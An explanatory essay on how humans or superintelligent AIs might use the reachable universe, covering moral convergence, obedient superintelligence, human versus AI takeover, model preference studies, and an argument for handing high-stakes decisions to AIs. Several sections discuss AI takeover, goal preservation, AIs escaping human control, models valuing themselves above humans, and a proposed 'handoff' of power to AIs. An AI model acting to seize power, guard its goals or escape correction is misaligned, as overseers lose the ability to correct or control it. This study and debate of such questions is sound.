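Alien civilisations are a problem for this view too. In an infinite universe, they may already have realised every kind of good life as fully as possible, leaving humanity nothing to add. MacAskill leans towards a version in which each further good life still makes an infinitesimal improvement. This preserves the ranking of humanity's options but makes everything humanity could do almost worthless on the overall scale.

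MacAskill considers suffering the strongest argument against the view. If bad experiences also have diminishing effects, then in a world with enough suffering of one kind, adding vastly more of it hardly matters, and a single barely good life could outweigh the addition. Counting suffering without limit would avoid this but bring back fanaticism, since a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh an almost certain utopia. MacAskill would instead set the floor on value astronomically low, so that further suffering hardly matters only in extreme cases. *The reified referent* raises a different worry, that valuing variety could encourage a civilisation to sacrifice stability and calm to explore more extreme experiences.

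The saturation view also gives people a reason to coordinate. If everyone in a rich future chose the best life for themselves and their choices converged, the world could be far more uniform than any of them wanted. Each person would gain by choosing the popular life, and no one could make the world varied by acting alone.

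## What people would do with an obedient superintelligence

An obedient superintelligence produces the future its operators ask for. Suppose somebody offered those operators a bargain in which human civilisation would last on Earth for ten billion years, and almost everyone would have a better life than anyone has ever had, with deep friendships, great discoveries and unspoiled nature. In return, humanity could never use anything outside the solar system.

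Most people and governments would probably prefer a good future confined to our solar system to the present state of the world. But they would be giving up all but one of 10²² star systems and, if value grows in proportion to the resources used, almost all the value the future could have had. Kind operators could still choose this, because distant galaxies hardly feature in what they want. If no company or country would ask for anything close to the best use of the reachable universe, it may matter little to the far future which of them controls a superintelligence. Democracy might not help either, since hardly any voters or interest groups press for a plan for other galaxies.

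The bargain exaggerates the problem in one respect, because an operator with an obedient superintelligence could have both the wonderful Earth and the galaxies. Most visions of humanity's future include expansion into space, and fear of rivals would give people another reason to claim distant matter. People are therefore more likely to use the galaxies thoughtlessly than to leave them alone.

Operators would not need to know the best use of a galaxy. They could ask the superintelligence to help them find out, or hand the decision to some careful process and wait. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes AI researchers who think that if people do this job correctly, it should not matter who does it, because every careful group would reach the same answer. But for this to work, operators would have to ask an open question and accept the answer, and different operators would have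 to get the same one.

### Wanting good things and wanting whatever is best

Mostly-great futures could be likely, even if they are a small fraction of possible futures, if enough people aimed at them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, compares them to aeroplanes, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal make one.

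However, people can do good without aiming at the good itself. Suppose two donors pay for forest reserves. The first loves forests, while the second wants to do whatever is best and thinks that means saving forests. If both became convinced that something else would do more good, only the second would switch. Philosophers say the first donor wants the good *de re* (the particular thing that is good) and the second wants it *de dicto* (whatever fits the description "good"). Given an obedient superintelligence, the first donor would ask for forests, while the second would ask it what would do the most good.

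Some philosophers find it strange to care about "the good" in the abstract, when a decent person cares directly about friends or the poor. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if only a narrow range of futures would be among the best, it would be a coincidence to reach one without anyone explicitly trying.

They then ask whether most people with power would come to understand what is good and want to bring it about. If so, even a global dictatorship could turn out well, because the dictator would work out what was best and do it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

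### Present agreement

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, and many of their disputes are about facts rather than values. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences.

But people with different ultimate aims can agree about health and wealth, just as the rival accounts of wellbeing do. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

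People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. If reflection works like a random walk, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so reflecting 10,000 times as long would leave them 100 times as far apart. But a random walk assumes that nothing draws people towards the same views, and optimists think good arguments do.

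*The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms* predicts that people will agree about slavery and disagree about ice cream. It argues that the questions they agree on matter more, since individuals can make their own choices about the rest. Leaving choices to individuals works when a choice affects only the person making it, but it can't settle how many people should exist or what rights to give digital minds. Many people have never considered those questions.

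### Past moral progress

Prevailing views on slavery, women and democracy have improved greatly over the last few centuries, and even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. If people made this progress because they became wiser and better educated, more could follow.

But people judge the past by values that the past gave them, so they would probably see progress whatever had happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which everyone on a beach at sunset sees a line of reflected light pointing straight at them. Liberal values may have spread partly by luck, and might not have spread if Germany had won the Second World War. Or they may have spread because they suit industrial economies, a reason that would disappear once human labour had no economic value. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a trend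 towards agreement does not, by itself, support moral realism. A realist would also need an account of how people actually came to agree.

The trend itself is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which found that over 40 years Western countries moved further from the rest of the world on issues such as divorce, homosexuality and abortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not vetted the study and that such changes are hard to measure.

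Even if the progress is real, whatever drove it may not work for the problems that remain. Women, workers and enslaved people helped win their rights by protesting, striking and arguing their case. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain, even if they are mistreated, and people who never come into existence cannot object.

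### Asking the superintelligence for moral advice

Bostrom has compared the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. A superintelligence could do it properly. It could correct people's factual mistakes, point out errors in their reasoning, and run billions of simulations for each person to show what they would think after millions of years of reflection. Disputes that rest on such mistakes might then disappear.

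However, an obedient AI gives this advice only to operators who want it, and they can limit the question. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Similarly, a religious operator might ask how best to serve the faith and rule out any answer that abandoned it.

Others might ask a superintelligence an open question and ignore the answer. Forethought imagines someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of honest reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. They might well buy the present anyway. Hearing the arguments might not change their mind, since an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection might not persuade them in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500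 BC.

Forethought suspects that most people today would reject such reflection as senseless, expect it not to change their views, or find the person they would become undesirably alien. But nobody has had a superintelligent adviser, so present attitudes are weak evidence of how people would respond to one. *The case for trying to make good futures better* accepts that the world might defer to superintelligent moral philosophers, but calls this "very far from a guarantee".

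### Whether abundance would make people generous

Superintelligence could make the people who control resources millions or billions of times richer than anyone is now. A second house usually adds less to its owner's life than the first, but helping a second stranger may seem just as good as helping the first. So very rich people might run out of things they want for themselves and spend the rest of their wealth on others.

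For illustration, suppose that someone who spends *x* dollars on themselves and *y* dollars on doing good gets the following satisfaction:

satisfaction = √*x* + *y* / 1,000

An extra dollar of selfish spending adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 1/1,000 when *x* reaches $250,000. This person would therefore spend their first $250,000 on themselves and give away the rest. With a billion dollars, they would give away 99.975%, even though they care only slightly about doing good.

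The calculation assumes that selfish wants are limited. Forethought points out that some people might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies or try to build more monuments than a rival. People could also have unlimited wants that are neither selfish nor good, such as spreading a mistaken ideology.

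Today's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at an assumed real return of 5%. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year. The $50 billion is a rough estimate based on the giving of people with more than $30 million, who gave about $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

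Billionaires look more generous when their giving is measured as a share of their spending. They reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. The typical American household put about 3% of its spending into gifts and charity, according to 2019 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This difference fits the abundance argument's prediction. But much of the wealth billionaires reinvest may never go to anyone else, and not all philanthropy aims to do what is best.

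Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) argues that people whose selfish wants can never be fully satisfied could still pay for something better if they acted together. In its main example, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each person has some basic wants that can be satisfied, an unlimited want for simulated copies of themselves, and a very weak preference for a good that everybody values, such as new civilisations of happy people. Each person values a dollar spent on their own copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

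| Who decides | Basic wants | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of the shared good, which more than makes up for caring five billion times less about it.

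The hard part is getting everyone to pay, because each person would rather others did. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses, and if it needs only 90%, people are tempted not to sign. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping governments that can collect taxes.

The result also depends on people's preferences. If all selfish wants can be fully satisfied, one ruler may devote more resources to the shared good than a crowd that cannot coordinate, because satisfying one person takes fewer resources than satisfying ten billion. If people set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes, coordination makes no difference. Many people seem to behave this way now, since learning that a charity does far more good per dollar rarely leads them to give more. The shared good could also be worthless or harmful, for example if people all wanted huge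 empty nature reserves or excessive punishment for wrongdoers.

### Ordinary economic motives

A more mundane forecast is that people would use an obedient superintelligence mostly to benefit themselves, their families and their friends. Owning one would be like having much more wealth, and people spend most of their wealth that way. They are far richer than their ancestors were, but they don't obviously give away a larger share. Customers would also prefer an AI that worked for them to one that worked for all humanity, just as employers hire people to work for the firm. On this forecast, companies would send probes to other galaxies for a return on their investment.

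Selfish spending can make the spenders happy, but it may harm others, as it harms farmed animals today. If AIs that could suffer turned out to be more productive or cheaper to train, their owners would have a selfish reason to let them suffer.

Defenders of self-interest can point out that it has made the world much richer, although very few people were aiming for that. Forethought replies that wealth is a special case, because trade makes both sides richer. Self-interested people have no reason to create extra happy lives that do not benefit them, and they may create miserable lives if they benefit from doing so. The best possible experiences may also be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person, in which case nobody would pursue them out of self-interest.

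The economic forecast is most convincing for the first years after superintelligence, when owners would still want the kinds of things people want today. It is less informative about how people would use galaxies that take millions of years to reach, because no consumer has ever faced that choice.

### If there is a moral truth, and if there is not

Forethought thinks that neither moral realism nor antirealism gives much reason to expect most people to aim at the same good future.

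If moral realism is true, people may well come to agree on the moral facts, but those facts could be very strange and require things that almost nobody wants to do. Internalists about moral judgement think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people may prefer not to learn the truth, just as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. If they are right, everybody could learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who accept that they ought to give to charity but don't.

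Under antirealism, what is moral depends on what people want, so there is no independent moral truth that might lead them to agree. On a simple version, the better outcome is whichever one the speaker prefers, and people's preferences differ. Asking what each person would prefer after ideal reflection may not resolve this, because people would also have to choose how to reflect. They could disagree about how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far to let arguments change their initial views.

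Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and wanted only to maximise pleasure, might disagree about which future to create. They would have to decide which experiences are most pleasant, including ones no human has had. Forethought compares reaching the same answer to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

Their disagreement would matter little if the other outcomes they favor were nearly as good as the best one. Forethought's pessimism here therefore depends on its claim that value per unit of resource is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are far more valuable than the rest.

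On one realist view, goodness is a quality that people feel directly in their experiences. If so, anyone who had a very good experience would tend to recognise it as good, and even selfish people might be drawn towards the same things. Forethought sees some merit in this argument but is not confident in it.

If people's values never converge, each person might conclude that they can only get a good future by seizing as much power as possible. Forethought disagrees. Suppose someone holds a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if they controlled everything. Multiplying their power by a hundred would raise that fraction only to a millionth. The future is worth far more if humans, AIs and aliens do tend to converge. In that case, with *F* at 10%, raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 would do as much good as the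 hundredfold gain in power.

### How much of the possible value to expect

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, is more hopeful about what people want. He focuses on their wishes for the far future rather than the short term, because he expects patient people to gain influence over time. He thinks people rarely want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves, that they care about fairness, and that most would want to act on better-informed versions of their own views. He also thinks group loyalty distorts these wishes only modestly, since wanting one's own nation to flourish is not so different from wanting people to flourish.

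He guesses that, with successful bargaining, a world shaped by humanity's long-term wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He bases this mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

Christiano also suspects that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create large populations or to ensure that new minds enjoy their lives. But if value is proportional to the resources used well, a future in which only those altruists used their share well would achieve about 1% of the possible value.

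In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate closer to 10% because of arguments like these, including the possibility that a minority with good values could trade with everyone else. After more analysis, he settled on 5–10%.

These figures are judgements, not the output of a model, but the change has a large effect on priorities. If the chance of survival is 80% and *F* is 1%, the expected loss from shortfall is about 400 times the expected loss from non-survival. The ratio falls to 76 if *F* is 5%, and to 36 if it is 10%. Shortfall still accounts for much more of the loss, but the case for working on it depends more on how easy that work is.

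### If one person seizes power

Obedient AIs could also help one person or a small group take over the world. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, compares this with a takeover by an AI acting for itself. Such an AI would not be safe, but the comparison gives some idea of how badly obedience could turn out.

Davidson expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty when they could get away with it, but developers can watch AIs much more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He found the AI models of the time humble, cooperative and kind.

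But Davidson thinks someone who seizes power would be more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They might also act out of sadism or revenge, which he considers less likely in an AI. However, a ruler whose position was secure would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people, and might behave better than they did while gaining power.

An AI that seized power would not be typical either, because its training would have failed in some important way. Davidson thinks the failure might be limited, since developers could give an AI good values but fail to make it accept human control. He also expects a superintelligent AI to avoid disastrous blunders, such as mishandling threats, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

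Davidson's main doubt is about how developers will train future systems. If most of the training consists of software projects and other automatically graded tasks, AIs may come to care mainly about making progress and finishing on time. An AI with those aims could waste much of the universe without being cruel. He still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. In a comment on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

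## What AIs would do if the choice were theirs

If people let a superintelligence decide how to use the universe, its early actions would be much easier to predict than its later ones. Energy and matter are useful for nearly any large project, so AIs with very different values might all begin by collecting them. How they eventually used these resources would depend on their values.

### What would help with almost any goal

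Suppose one AI wants as many happy people as possible, another wants to prove theorems, and a third wants to make tiny cubes of titanium. All three could get more of what they want with more energy and matter, so each has a reason to collect starlight and send out probes. Each would also want to protect its resources from rivals. It would want to keep its goal from changing too, because a later version with a different goal would use those resources for something else. Researchers call this tendency of different goals to lead to similar behavior "instrumental convergence".

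An AI's early behaviour would therefore reveal little about its plans. An AI that planned to make titanium cubes might first spend millions of years surrounding stars with solar collectors, and an outside observer could not distinguish it from an AI preparing homes for happy people.

Some goals give much weaker reasons to expand. An AI that wanted only to look after one garden would want a second galaxy only to keep rivals away from the garden. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that human values are similarly "resource-satiable", since most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI whose goal was linear in resources would be indifferent between the two.

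In a 2024 model by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, agents with randomly drawn preferences shared only weak tendencies towards choices that left less to chance, kept more options open and made their own preferences less likely to change. This is a reason not to assume that every AI would expand as far as it could. There is more reason to expect expansion from an AI that already has a large-scale goal, although a safe one might still leave alone anything others had a claim to.

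### A universe with nobody to enjoy it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear that AIs would ultimately use the reachable universe for something worthless. In *Losing the Future*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they picture the region within ten thousand light years of Earth, ten thousand years from now. Machines have enclosed every star to harvest its energy, and nobody is happy about it.

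They argue that joy will exist in the distant future only if some mind wants it there, or if it is the most efficient way of doing something else. They doubt that it is efficient, since the chess computer Deep Blue played very well without feeling anything, and they guess that a superintelligence could run galaxies the same way. So the AI would have to want joy for its own sake. They know of no reason why gradient descent, the training process that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance, would produce an AI that wants this. An AI that started out conscious might remove its own consciousness if being conscious didn't help it achieve its goals.

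Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is significantly less than 50%, and that the chance of it caring about happy experiences is lower still, though they would not be shocked to be wrong. Even an AI that valued happiness could disappoint them by filling galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure.

The AIs they have in mind kill everyone and so are not safe, but the argument about joy does not depend on the killing. Developers can train an AI to be honest and obedient by checking how it treats people, but those checks reveal little about what it would prefer to do with an empty galaxy. A well-behaved AI with a free choice could therefore use the stars in the same way as the unsafe ones, though it would at least be willing to tell people its plans and to stop if they objected.

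### Which AIs would be good successors

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs people could reasonably hand the universe to. He distinguished whether an AI has experiences that matter morally from whether the world goes well when the AI gets what it wants, two questions that are easy to confuse. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still use the universe for something worthless.

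People who think of AIs as humanity's children tend to trust them with the future. Christiano thinks comparing them to companies is just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. He also worries about sympathy for AIs, because developers will be able to make AIs that seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted such an AI's goals might look like a monster.

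He would count an AI as a good successor only if he preferred giving it control to taking a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. The future it created would therefore have to be worth at least 90% as much as the one an aligned AI would create. If an aligned AI's future would be worth 0.5, for example, a good successor's would have to be worth at least 0.45.

Christiano describes a method, which he admits is implausible, to show that some unaligned AIs might pass. People simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, and then give its members control of the real world. If the simulated civilisation is typical of those that evolution produces, as humanity may be, it is hard to see why its future should be worth much less than humanity's. The simulators first test whether its members would make the same offer to someone else,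 to avoid handing control to a ruthless civilisation. If every decent civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, which Christiano thinks is much better than each of them running a 10% risk of extinction.

Readers objected that a civilisation selected for human-like decency is effectively aligned already. They added that predicting what aliens would do with real power might be as hard as aligning an AI.

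Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lost by building it, but said that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. He still strongly prefers an aligned AI, because people who control their AI can spend centuries studying the question and then hand over power if that seems best. If they hand over power first and turn out to be wrong, they probably cannot take it back.

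### AIs that learned from human writing

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes low estimates like these partly to the stereotype of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. People who picture it assume that an AI's preferences will be random or alien unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to prevent this. The evidence for this explanation includes a Twitter poll, which may help explain why people expect worthless futures but cannot show that they are wrong.

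A better reason for optimism is that language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of the things people care about, so their preferences do not start out random. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that what this text says about AI affects how well the finished model behaves, and that later training weakens the effect without removing it. Human writing can therefore have a lasting influence on a model's character, but that influence is not always good, because the writing includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers.

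An AI could also know what people value without wanting it, as successful con artists do. In his comparison of human and AI takeovers for Forethought, Davidson accepts that an AI that seized power might have very alien values and create nothing worthwhile. He thinks this is less likely with a human ruler.

### Norms shared with other civilisations

An AI's own preferences might not settle the matter. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might follow norms that it shares with advanced minds elsewhere. His argument runs roughly as follows:

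1. Humanity is probably not alone. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. They might be alien civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or whoever runs the simulation if our world is one.
2. The host may care about what happens in places it does not control, such as the region around Earth.
3. Its members may share norms. They might have developed similar values as they advanced, or they might coordinate. Members too far apart to communicate could still predict one another's choices and take those predictions into account.
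4. People would have reasons to respect these norms. It could be prudent, if others treat humanity according to how it behaves. It could also be right, in the way that a guest ought to follow the rules of the house.
5. A superintelligence would be better than people at working out the norms and acting on them. People should therefore build one that will be a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates and does not insist on getting its own way.

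If each step independently had an 80% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 33% chance. But the steps are not equally strong. The first could be true in several separate ways, such as if the universe is large enough to contain almost anything.

The third step is the weakest. Bostrom accepts that the host's members might have conflicting aims, in which case there may be no shared norms to follow. If shared norms exist, an AI would have to infer them without hearing from any member, by predicting minds whose biology and history it knows nothing about. Such predictions are most reliable for minds like the AI's own, but it is least likely to learn anything new from those minds.

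A great deal would depend on the content of the norms. Bostrom expects that a good citizen could use some of its resources as it liked, but he does not say what share. He mentions several ways of weighing members' wishes, such as one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of energy. If votes were allocated by energy, humanity's present wishes would have almost no weight.

A superintelligence might understand the norms and still ignore them. Bostrom expects it to comply where that is prudent, but to act on moral reasons only if it has moral motives. Some of the prudential reasons may depend on ignorance, since an AI that is unsure who might be watching has more reason to behave well than one that has found out. He also concludes that if most of the host consists of misaligned AIs, and misalignment generally produces the same goal, the host might prefer humanity to fail at alignment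 too. He presents all this as a draft that leaves out many relevant considerations.

### Whether today's models have consistent preferences

Nobody can test these predictions on a superintelligence yet, but researchers can ask existing models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, switching the order of the outcomes for half of the trials.

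They then looked for a single scale that could explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μₓ* and a spread *σₓ*, and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

Φ converts a distance on the scale into a probability. If *x* is one unit above *y* and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

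The fitted scale correctly predicted 92% of the choices by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that the researchers had held back from the fitting. The figure for a program that answered at random was 50.3%, which is evidence that GPT-4o's choices were not arbitrary. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, and more capable models were generally more consistent. Some preferences were alarming, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

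Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. But a model that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot reply that two outcomes are too different to compare, so the method cannot distinguish that view from indifference. Even if a model's answers rank outcomes consistently, the ranking may have no effect on what the model does.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first confirmed that the models' preferences were consistent. Scales fitted to some of the models' choices predicted, on average, 94% of the choices held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome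 if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other AI models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

| Entry compared with its rival | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
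| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs, is no different from chance. The other results show that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges noticed the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent rankings are not evidence of preferences that motivate a model in other settings.

Their result is less informative about an AI with a free choice. Developers train models to do good work whoever benefits, so a model could have real preferences that never affect the quality of its essays. A superintelligence deciding what to do with a galaxy would choose directly between outcomes, which is closer to the original test. Even then, its actions would be a better guide to its preferences than its statements. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that when models had to choose actions with uncertain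 results, preferences inferred from their choices described their later actions substantially better than the preferences they stated.

### What models say about cosmic questions

Few experiments have asked models about choices on the scale of a galaxy. One of them, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (March 2026), gave models 30 scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. (ECL is a theory of cooperation between distant minds that reason alike, and ASI means artificial superintelligence.) In each scenario, a model could put human welfare first, reduce suffering, or follow the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host.

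Without further guidance, Anthropic's Claude models mostly chose human welfare, and OpenAI's GPT models mostly chose to reduce suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option 18% of the time, more often than the Claude or GPT models did.

The experimenter then gave the models a set of principles for a superintelligence that is 90% confident the cosmic host exists. The table shows how much this raised the share of cosmic answers.

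| Model | Change in cosmic answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 percentage points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 |

With 30 scenarios, a 17-point change is about five scenarios and a 3-point change is about one. Most results come from three runs, so the small changes may be noise. Even with these principles, Gemini 3 Pro ranked the cosmic option last in 53% of cases.

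Reading the principles sometimes moved models in a direction their author might not expect. In one scenario, trillions of simulated beings suffered intensely for the sake of cosmic coordination. Several models that had first chosen the cosmic option switched to ending the suffering after reading the principles, because the document also gave absolute priority to preventing severe harm. Another version, which left out aliens, simulations and human welfare and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies everyone should adopt, moved Gemini 3 Pro further, by 25 points. This suggests that the model was responding to more than the mention of aliens, but this version also dropped the ban on severe suffering, which may explain some of the difference.

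AI models wrote the scenarios and most of the principles, so the test may partly measure how well one model recognises science fiction written by another. The principles appeared only in a prompt, and training a model on them might have a much larger effect.

In May 2026, *The AIs seem like EAs* tested ten configurations of seven models, including GPT-5.5, on moral questions about money and careers. Their answers were close to those of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. But when asked simply which jobs are morally best, the models typically gave a vague, conventional reply. They gave the effective altruist answer when also asked to pick one using their best judgement.

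In 20 to 30 informal exchanges, most of them from late 2025, models from several companies named consciousness, suffering and wellbeing when asked to reason carefully and without bias about what matters. When asked only "Does anything matter?", they gave existentialist or nihilistic replies. They would also argue for nihilism at length if asked to.

### What developers tell models about the long-term future

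The principles that AI companies publish for their models contain no plan for other galaxies. OpenAI's principles bar models from pursuing the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, which leaves little guidance for a model that nobody is instructing.

In its 2026 description of Claude's character, Anthropic says it is fairly optimistic about a future that combines very advanced technology with roughly today's diversity and balance of power. It would rather start from there than risk a more centralised path, even one based on values that sound appealing now. It also wants to avoid, for now, giving AIs high-stakes power that people could not take back.

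Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good by the standards of a true, universal morality, if there is one. If there is not, it hopes that Claude will follow whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into or, failing that, ideals such as honesty and care, refined by reflection. A superintelligence that took this seriously would probably keep its options open for a long time. These hopes do not determine what it would do afterwards, because that depends on what the true morality or the eventual consensus turned out to be.

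### From a model's answers to a superintelligence's choices

Training can give models different stated values. *Is friendly AI an attractor?* describes a late 2025 test in which 22 models from five companies were asked how they would feel about having more or less of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness and obedience. All of them opposed becoming more deceptive or more power-seeking. The correlation between a model's stated preferences and the author's own ratings of which traits make an AI aligned was between about 0.6 and 0.7 for Anthropic's models, but only 0.04 for Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's xAI. If every capable model naturally developed good values, the gap should have been smaller.

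The ratings favour AIs that accept control, so a model whose answers supported more independence for itself scored badly even if its other values were admirable. The answers may also be polite rather than true. For example, GPT-4o gave answers opposed to becoming more manipulative or sycophantic, although users had widely criticised it for being both.

A superintelligence would also have far more time to think than any model in these tests. It might notice contradictions in its values, decide that some of those values were accidents of training, and drop them. Human values may change just as much, and Forethought expects them to shift dramatically over long periods. But nobody knows whether an AI's values would change through reflection in ways that people would endorse after reflecting themselves.

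Even a stable and sincere answer might not settle what an AI would do with the universe. An AI that cared about consciousness, suffering and wellbeing might fill the galaxies with varied and joyful lives, fill them with happiness machines, or keep them empty so that nobody could ever suffer there.

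## Whether AIs should be given the choice

Nobody can reliably predict how a free superintelligence would use the galaxies, but people have no tested plan for them either. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs would still choose better than humans. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He favours a "handoff", a transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AIs, and compares it to representative democracy, in which voters already leave most decisions to somebody else.

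### The case for a handoff

Adelstein expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, judgement and speed. Like Davidson, he thinks developers can aim for good character, which evolution did not, and he finds current models already friendlier and more reflective than people. He considers Claude too inconsistent to be president, but if it were consistent enough, he would generally prefer its decisions to most presidents'. A superintelligence should also be better than people at problems such as dividing up space without a wasteful race, or stopping a small group from threatening a civilisation of many galaxies. Some threats might develop too fast for any human to respond.

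Adelstein finds it frightening that an AI could have all these strengths and use them only to preserve the moral beliefs of the early twenty-first century. He thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first society without terrible moral errors. He therefore wants AIs that study moral questions and change their values when they find better arguments.

He compares three kinds of world and guesses that each has less than a tenth of the value of the one before.

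| World | What directs the use of resources | Value, if an optimal world is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The right set of values | 1 |
| Compromise | A compromise among reasonable moral views | Under 0.1 |
| Unguided | No particular moral aim, much as today | Under 0.01 |

He thinks a handoff done well would probably lead to the optimal world if moral realism is true and to the compromise world if it is not. Without a handoff, he expects the unguided world. In the compromise world, AIs would act as if a parliament of moral theories were in charge, with each theory's share of seats based on how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. In his example, the total view gets half the seats, views on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people get 30%, and critical-level views get 20%.

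The argument depends heavily on these guesses. If they are right, a handoff that led to a compromise world only one time in ten, and was worthless otherwise, would still do at least as well as no handoff. If an unguided world were worth half as much as a compromise world, the handoff would have to lead to a compromise world at least half the time to do as well as no handoff.

The low figure for the compromise world is hard to reconcile with his example. If the parliament divided the galaxies in proportion to seats, supporters of the total view would control half of them and could produce about half the value possible on their view. The figure falls below a tenth only if the right theory has few seats, or if supporters of the other theories use their shares in ways that are bad by its standards. The figure for the unguided world is also open to doubt. Christiano guessed that a world shaped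 by successful bargaining would achieve about a tenth of the possible value, which is close to Adelstein's figure for a compromise world. But Christiano did not assume that people would have to hand their decisions to AIs to get it.

### Six conditions

Adelstein would not hand decisions to any AI that exists today. He sets six conditions:

- Alignment: people have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. It could come from consistently good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from research that examines their internal workings.
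- Philosophical aptitude: the AIs want to find moral truths, change their minds in response to evidence, and sometimes hold views that people reject.
- No lock-in: the AIs do not try to make their present values permanent.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly more capable than people before they receive most of them.
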